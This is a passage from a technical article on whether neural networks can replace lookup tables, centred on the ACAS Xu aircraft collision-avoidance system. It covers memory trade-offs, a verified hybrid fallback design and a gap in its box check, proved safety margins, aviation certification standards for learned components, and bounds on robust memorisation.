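The same calculation applies to the networks that Irfan and colleagues trained on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The table below assumes four bytes per score or weight.

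| | Jia and Rinard, small network | Jia and Rinard, large network | Irfan and colleagues, 50 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 860,672 | 860,672 | 121 million |
| Table with all five scores | 17 MB | 17 MB | 2.4 GB |
| Table with advisories only | 0.32 MB | 0.32 MB | 45 MB |
| Network weights | 0.04 MB | 0.25 MB | 0.8 MB |
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% | 94.4% |
| Exceptions | 26,900 | 12,600 | 6.8 million |
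| Weights and exceptions together | 0.12 MB | 0.28 MB | 26 MB |

The small network makes more than twice as many errors as the large one, but together with its exceptions it needs less than half the memory. For the drone system, the exceptions take about 30 times as much memory as the networks. Irfan and colleagues report that the networks are 2,600 times smaller than the table. Including the exceptions reduces that factor to about 90, or to 1.7 if the table stores only advisories. Most of the saving therefore depends on tolerating the networks' errors.

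A table of advisories omits the scores, so it cannot fully replace a network. Jia and Rinard explain that the aircraft system combines the scores in a filter that makes it more robust to uncertain measurements. A network provides approximate scores at every point, including the exceptions.

### Keeping only the dangerous part of the table

An overall agreement rate does not show where a network disagrees with the table. In the ACAS Xu table, about 95% of the entries for intruders more than 10,000 feet away are "clear of conflict", so a network could match most of them by always giving that advisory. Below 5,000 feet, only 15% of entries are "clear of conflict", while 38% are strong left and 36% are strong right. Networks trained on this table agree with it less often at short range, where a wrong advisory matters most.

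One proposed design for ACAS Xu deals with this by keeping the table wherever the network might depart from it. The designers prepare the system on the ground in five steps:

1. Cut the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points.
2. For each box, collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Use DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation verifier, to try to prove that the network gives no other advisory anywhere in the box.
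4. Where DeepPoly fails, try an exact solver, either Reluplex or a similar tool called Planet.
5. Store every box that still fails, along with the table's entries for it.

In flight, a small conventional program checks whether the current encounter lies in a stored box. If it does, the table's entries determine the advisory; otherwise, the network does. The proofs cover all inputs between the grid points, so the aircraft doesn't need to round its readings, which Jia and Rinard's system requires.

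The designers tested this for aircraft at the same altitude with both speeds fixed, which leaves three inputs and 304,000 boxes. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per set of networks, and the exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided.

The stored boxes took 974 kB for the networks that Katz and colleagues had analysed. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 41,000 boxes, or 13% of the total. Two newly trained designs needed only 4.0 and 4.1 kB, or about 170 boxes each. One of these has the same layers as the older networks, so the improvement did not require a larger network. The designers wanted the closest possible copy of the table, so they trained on all of it and encouraged overfitting, which developers normally avoid because it makes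 a model worse on new data.

The reported memory is slightly too low, because 24 bytes hold only the six numbers that mark a box's boundaries, and the fallback also needs the table's outputs. Storing five two-byte scores at each of the eight corners adds 80 bytes per box and brings the total for 170 boxes to about 18 kB. This is still less than the 53 kB for one network's weights.

The larger uncertainty is whether the result extends to the whole system. The designers chose the two speeds because they are the worst case "most of the time", which does not prove the result for other speeds. Letting both speeds vary would raise the number of boxes to 36.8 million. If each box took as long to check as before, the exact solvers would take eight to eleven months on the same computer. If the same share failed, there would be about 21,000 failed boxes, and storing their boundaries would take 0.8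 MB. Repeating this for all nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation would bring the total to about 7 MB, compared with the designers' figure of 4 GB for the table. The design would still save most of the memory if the failure rate did not rise much.

### An advisory that the box check can miss

The check allows the system's outputs to differ from the table in some places, although the designers claim an exact match. Consider a table with one input and grid points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its advisory is a left turn at 2 and "clear of conflict" at the other four points. A network that always outputs "clear of conflict" passes the check in every box. The boxes from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 each have a corner with that advisory, so the network may output it throughout both. The fallback therefore stores nothing, and the system never outputs the left turn.

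The same thing can happen with more inputs wherever an advisory occupies a layer only one grid point thick. Running the network on every grid point would expose these cases, and takes about a second for a grid the size of Jia and Rinard's. Enumeration complements the verifier because it checks the points where the table defines the answer exactly, while the verifier checks the space between them.

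### Whether the table is the right answer

In the hybrid design, the table is the standard of correctness, so any unexpected difference between the network's output and the table counts as a fault. But the network's output can sometimes be better than the table's, as Katz and colleagues had already suggested.

Irfan and colleagues compared the two over whole encounters. They divided the relative positions and headings of two aircraft into 34.6 million cells. For each cell, they computed which advisories the system could give and which cells the aircraft could reach one second later. Repeating this gives a minimum distance that the aircraft are guaranteed to keep once they are at the same altitude. The analysis assumed constant speeds of 186 and 142 feet per second, and allowed each aircraft's turn rate to differ from its intended value by up to a fixed error. In the table below, a distance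 under 500 feet counts as a possible collision.

| Start of the encounter | Turn-rate error | Guaranteed distance, table | Guaranteed distance, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart horizontally or vertically | 0°/s | 781 ft | 1,000 ft |
| Far apart horizontally or vertically | 0.1°/s | 410 ft | 819 ft |
| Far apart horizontally or vertically | 0.2°/s | 280 ft | 475 ft |
| Same altitude, far apart horizontally | 0°/s | 2,756 ft | 2,601 ft |
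| Same altitude, far apart horizontally | 0.3°/s | 541 ft | 993 ft |
| Same altitude, far apart horizontally | 0.5°/s | 460 ft | 820 ft |

The network has the larger guaranteed distance in every row except the one for aircraft at the same altitude with exact turn rates. In two rows, the analysis proves that the network is safe but does not prove that the table is. These distances are lower limits, and the method includes some movements that no real aircraft could make, so the network's advantage may come partly from being easier to analyse. Still, the network differs from the table at 5.6% of the grid points, and its results undermine the assumption that a learned copy must be worse than its original.

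This also weakens the claim that the right outputs are known. The developers know the table's entry at each grid point. For readings between grid points, the usual rule is to take the nearest entry, but nobody has shown that this gives the best advisory.

### What certification requires of the learned part

Even where a network is smaller than a table, an aircraft maker must persuade a regulator to accept it. Aviation standards cover conventional software, including the lookup tables, the fallback and the program that switches between them, but they were not written for components that learn their behaviour from training data. The designers of the hybrid system therefore built a structured argument with about 120 elements, including claims, evidence and reasoning. Regulators had already accepted the standardised table, but the designers judged that copying it accurately might not be enough,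 so they added simulations that compare the learned system with the table over whole encounters.

A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and SAE International, a standards organisation for engineers, has been preparing a standard for such components since 2019. It is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. In slides from September 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development and described it as the first international standard of its kind. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, the document is still a draft and the target is now 31 December 2026. The target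 for a companion report on use cases has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also still writing its rules. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. As of early autumn 2026, a developer who wants to replace a table with a network therefore has no finished standard or European rules to follow, while a developer who keeps the table can follow established ones.

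Trained neural networks are difficult to treat like other avionics software because nobody can trace their behaviour back to written requirements line by line. A proof or a complete enumeration can partly make up for that, which is the aim of the hybrid design. EUROCAE's page gives a different and questionable reason for treating AI separately, that it is fundamentally non-deterministic. A trained network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, and it returns the same output for the same input if the hardware adds the numbers in the same order each time.

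### Nearest neighbours instead of a grid

Labelled photographs do not form a grid, so the equivalent of a table lookup is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. The rule needs no training, and Yang and colleagues' proof shows that it is locally robust at every point of a well-separated list.

The rule also provides a certificate for new inputs. Let d₁ be the distance from an input to the closest stored example, and d₂ the distance to the closest example with a different label. The prediction cannot change within a radius of

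R = (d₂ − d₁)/2,

because moving the input by less than R changes every distance by less than R. In the one-feature classifier's training data, the input 0.5 is 0.1 from the example at 0.4 and 0.2 from the example at 0.7. Its certified radius is 0.05, exactly the distance to the threshold at 0.55.

The main drawbacks of storing the examples are the memory and search they require. The 60,000 MNIST training images take 47 MB at one byte per pixel, and comparing a new image with all of them takes 47 million pixel comparisons. A network with 100,000 weights takes 0.4 MB and about 100,000 multiplications. A program can shorten the search by discarding examples that don't affect the boundary, such as the three points other than 0.4 and 0.7 in the one-feature data.

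A more basic problem is that the stored photograph closest to a new one may show a different subject. Moving a detailed photograph a few pixels to the side can change most of its pixel values without changing its subject. People train networks on photographs to get correct answers for images that nobody has stored, so the known-inputs objection does not apply to that use.

### How large a network must be to replace the list

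A network that gives the right label throughout a ball around each listed point is a robust memoriser of the list. One can build such a network by hand. Let c be a listed point with d features. The following sum measures how far an input x lies outside the L∞ ball of radius ε around c:

s(x) = Σ [ReLU(xⱼ − cⱼ − ε) + ReLU(cⱼ − xⱼ − ε)].

The sum s(x) for a point is zero inside the ball around that point and positive outside. The network computes ReLU(1 − s(x)/γ) for each point and scores each class by adding the values of its points. If any two points with different labels are at least 2ε + γ apart in L∞ distance, where γ > 0, the network gives the right label throughout every ball. Inside the ball around c, the point c contributes 1 to its own class, and every point with a different label contributes 0 because its sum s(x) is at least γ.

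This takes 2d + 1 ReLUs per point, so 15 are enough for the five points of the one-feature example, and the MNIST training set would take 94 million. The weights contain the coordinates of every listed point, so the network is the lookup table in another form and saves no memory.

A counting argument limits how much smaller a network can be. If its layout is fixed and it has P weights of b bits each, at most 2^(Pb) different networks are possible. N points can have C classes in C^N different combinations. To be able to reproduce any of these combinations, the layout needs

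P · b ≥ N · log₂ C.

For Jia and Rinard's grid, with 860,672 points and five advisories, the right-hand side is 2.00 million bits. Their large network has 61,705 weights of 32 bits, or 1.97 million bits, which is just short of that. Their small network has about a sixth of the required bits and still agrees with the table at 96.87% of the points. This is possible because neighbouring points usually share an advisory, so the table is far from random. Engineers have also tried decision trees and compressing the table in blocks, which exploit the same regularity. Irfan and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks did better than decision trees.

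Robustness can require additional weights. For example, a network can distinguish two inputs with d features, one all zeros with label A and the other all ones with label B, by reading a single feature. But if it reads only k features, an attacker can start from either input and set those k features to one half, which moves the input an L2 distance of √k/2. The network then reads the same values in both cases, so it gets at least one label wrong. To be robust at radius r around both inputs, it must therefore read more than 4r² features. That means at least 10 features for a radius of 1.58, the larger of Leino and colleagues' MNIST radii, and at least 101 for a radius of 5.

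### What the network adds in each case

The table applies these distinctions to the input sets discussed so far.

| Case | Inputs known? | Right outputs known? | Table feasible? | What the network adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft readings rounded to a grid | Yes, as a list | Yes, if the table is the standard | Yes, if memory allows | Saves memory, but makes errors and takes longer per query |
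| Aircraft readings without rounding | Yes, as ranges | Only at grid points | Only by using the nearest entry | Interpolates, sometimes with a larger proved safety margin |
| Region with one confirmed label | Yes, as a region | Yes | Yes, as a list of regions | Nothing inside the region |
| Largest of twenty numbers | Yes, by rule | Yes, by rule | No, but short code replaces it | Nothing, except as an object of study |
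| Images of a modelled road | Yes, through the camera's position | Yes, except where positions look alike | Yes, but a full search is slow | Answers quickly and narrows the search |
| Photographs of new scenes | No | No | No | Gives answers for images that nobody has stored |
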